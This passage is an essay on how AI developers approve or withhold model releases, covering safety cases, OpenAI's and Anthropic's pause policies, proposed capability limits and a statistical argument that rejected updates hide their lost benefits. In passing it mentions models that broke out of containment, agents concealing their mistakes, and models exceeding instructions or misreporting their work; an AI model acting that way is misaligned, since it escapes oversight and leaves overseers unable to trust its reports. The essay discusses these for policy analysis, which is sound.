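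Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The same organization is therefore both proposer and approver. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that such an approver can refuse a valuable release, but not how often the company failed to refuse when it should have.

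### Safety cases

On the day that news of the shelving broke, OpenAI published guidelines for a stricter kind of approval, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as organized arguments, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. For AI, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

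According to *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), engineers usually start by deciding which parts of the world belong to the system and which to its surroundings. They then specify the conditions in which the system will operate, judge how likely and serious each risk is, and collect evidence that their precautions work. Long doubts that these steps carry over to advanced AI. For example, an agent that can write programs and use the internet can change its own surroundings, which makes it hard to say where the system ends.

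A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a significance test does, but nobody can calculate how often a dangerous model would pass a review of its safety case, whereas a significance test has a known error rate. A developer can also complete a safety case without estimating what people lose because of the delay in approval.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticizes a proposal under which a company must halt development if outside auditors are not convinced by its argument that a model is safe. Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to make that argument convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgment, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and would probably approve dangerous models. Westover adds that reviews before release would miss risks such as the theft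 of a model the company never deployed. Westover's preferred stopgap includes barring companies from using an AI model for AI research until six months after making it.

Westover also mentions the opposite error of pausing for too long, which delays the benefits of AI and lets an adversary get ahead. Both errors are possible because the standard is vague. A timid auditor could find a gap in any argument, while an auditor who wanted the company's business could accept a weak one.

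*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives some support to the view that developers have moved too fast. The institute believes that progress has outpaced several risk management practices and that dangers now appear earlier, during development. OpenAI's history fits this pattern, since the company tightened security after models had broken out. Still, a few serious incidents cannot show how many useful projects the old rules delayed.

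### Promises to pause in a race

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this with a policy that no longer binds it to pause on its own. Billy Perrigo's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), in TIME, quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, arguing that a unilateral commitment made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would lead development and the world might be less safe. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports. It may still delay a model if it believes it leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant.

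This reasoning is close to an expected-value calculation, because it compares releasing a model with what would probably happen otherwise. The worst case no longer decides the matter, since Anthropic thinks it could happen even if the company stopped. The argument depends on the downside of a pause, which Anthropic asserted but did not estimate.

Chris Painter of METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told TIME the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Painter worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without setting off an alarm, much as quality declines in bio-creep.

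Westover also argues for pausing early because a company that gives something up by stopping now shows rivals and governments that it is serious, whereas a promise to stop later is hard to believe. The case for pausing therefore depends largely on whether other companies would follow. Suppose a general pause would prevent 100 units of harm, and pausing alone would do 10 units of harm. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that the others follow is above 10%. Anthropic appears to think the chance is low, but it has not published an estimate.

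OpenAI also said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every developer reserves this right, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a pause coordinated with other developers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement may be hard to reach. Anthropic's leaders called for a slowdown the same month.

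On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

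The two executives wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it. This is worst-case caution about losing control, since no benefit could outweigh that loss. For everything short of it, the plan relies on proof at each stage. But the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits.

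OpenAI also says that it paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". That would be a good reason for shared rules, which would delay every developer equally. But a company has an interest in saying that its caution put it at a disadvantage, and outsiders cannot judge how large the disadvantage was without figures.

### Why the record favors caution

Even honest reviewers of past decisions can misjudge them, because they can see who was hurt by a harmful release but usually find no evidence of the benefit lost when an improvement was rejected. Suppose a developer tests 100 updates on 600 requests each. Half of the updates would raise the assistant's success rate by two percentage points, and half would lower it by two. The next table gives the expected results of two approval rules, assuming the updates' effects are additive.

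| Result | 5% significance test | Empirical success rule |
|---|---|---|
| Good updates approved | 13 | 42 |
| Harmful updates approved | 0.2 | 8 |
| Good updates rejected | 37 | 8 |
| Total change in points | +26 | +68 |

Someone who reviews only the approved updates sees the first two rows. In those rows, the 5% significance test looks almost perfect, while the empirical success rule has approved eight harmful updates. But the empirical success rule gains more than twice as much, because the significance test rejects 37 good updates, which the reviewer never sees. An approver who tightened the rule after each visible failure would keep improving the record of approved updates while making users worse off.

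This selection problem can also hide harm. If an update makes users slightly too trusting, or an agent conceals its mistakes, the approver may count the release as a success. The drug studies had the same problem, since drugs are withdrawn only for dangers that somebody noticed. It is therefore weak evidence to cite a clean record as a sign that an approver is too cautious, or a few scandals as a sign that it is too hasty.

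### Finding out what rejected updates would have done

Comparisons between countries provided some of the missing data for drugs. The pharmacologist William Wardell found in *Introduction of New Therapeutic Drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Researchers could then examine how British patients had fared with drugs that Americans could not get. A similar comparison is possible for AI when a developer releases an update in one country first or a rival releases a model with the same abilities.

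A developer can also learn from updates that it withholds and later releases. If a delayed update raises the share of good answers by two percentage points on release, users missed two good answers per hundred requests during the delay. This method probably overstates the value of the average rejected update, because developers repair and release the most promising ones. The repaired version may also perform differently from the rejected one.

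Limited trials of borderline updates avoid this bias if the developer chooses the updates at random. In the example with 100 updates, about 37 would beat the old version in the test but miss the 5% threshold, and about 29 of those would be good. If the developer released ten of the 37 to a small share of users, about eight should be improvements, and the developer would learn that its threshold was too strict. A developer whose borderline updates mostly did harm would learn the opposite.

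Such trials are suitable only when a bad update can do limited, reversible harm. If the possible harm is greater, the developer can still run a withheld model on recorded requests in an isolated environment, where its answers reach no one and it cannot act on real systems. OpenAI could publish how many more tasks GPT-6.1 Astra completed than GPT-6 Astra, and how often each version exceeded its instructions or misreported its work. Outsiders could then decide for themselves how heavily to weigh the harm against the extra tasks completed.

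Before each decision, developers could also record the benefit they expect from the update, the harm they fear and how long they expect the delay to last. If they approve the update, they could check the forecasts of benefit and harm against real use. If they reject it, the record would at least show whether anyone had considered what users would lose.
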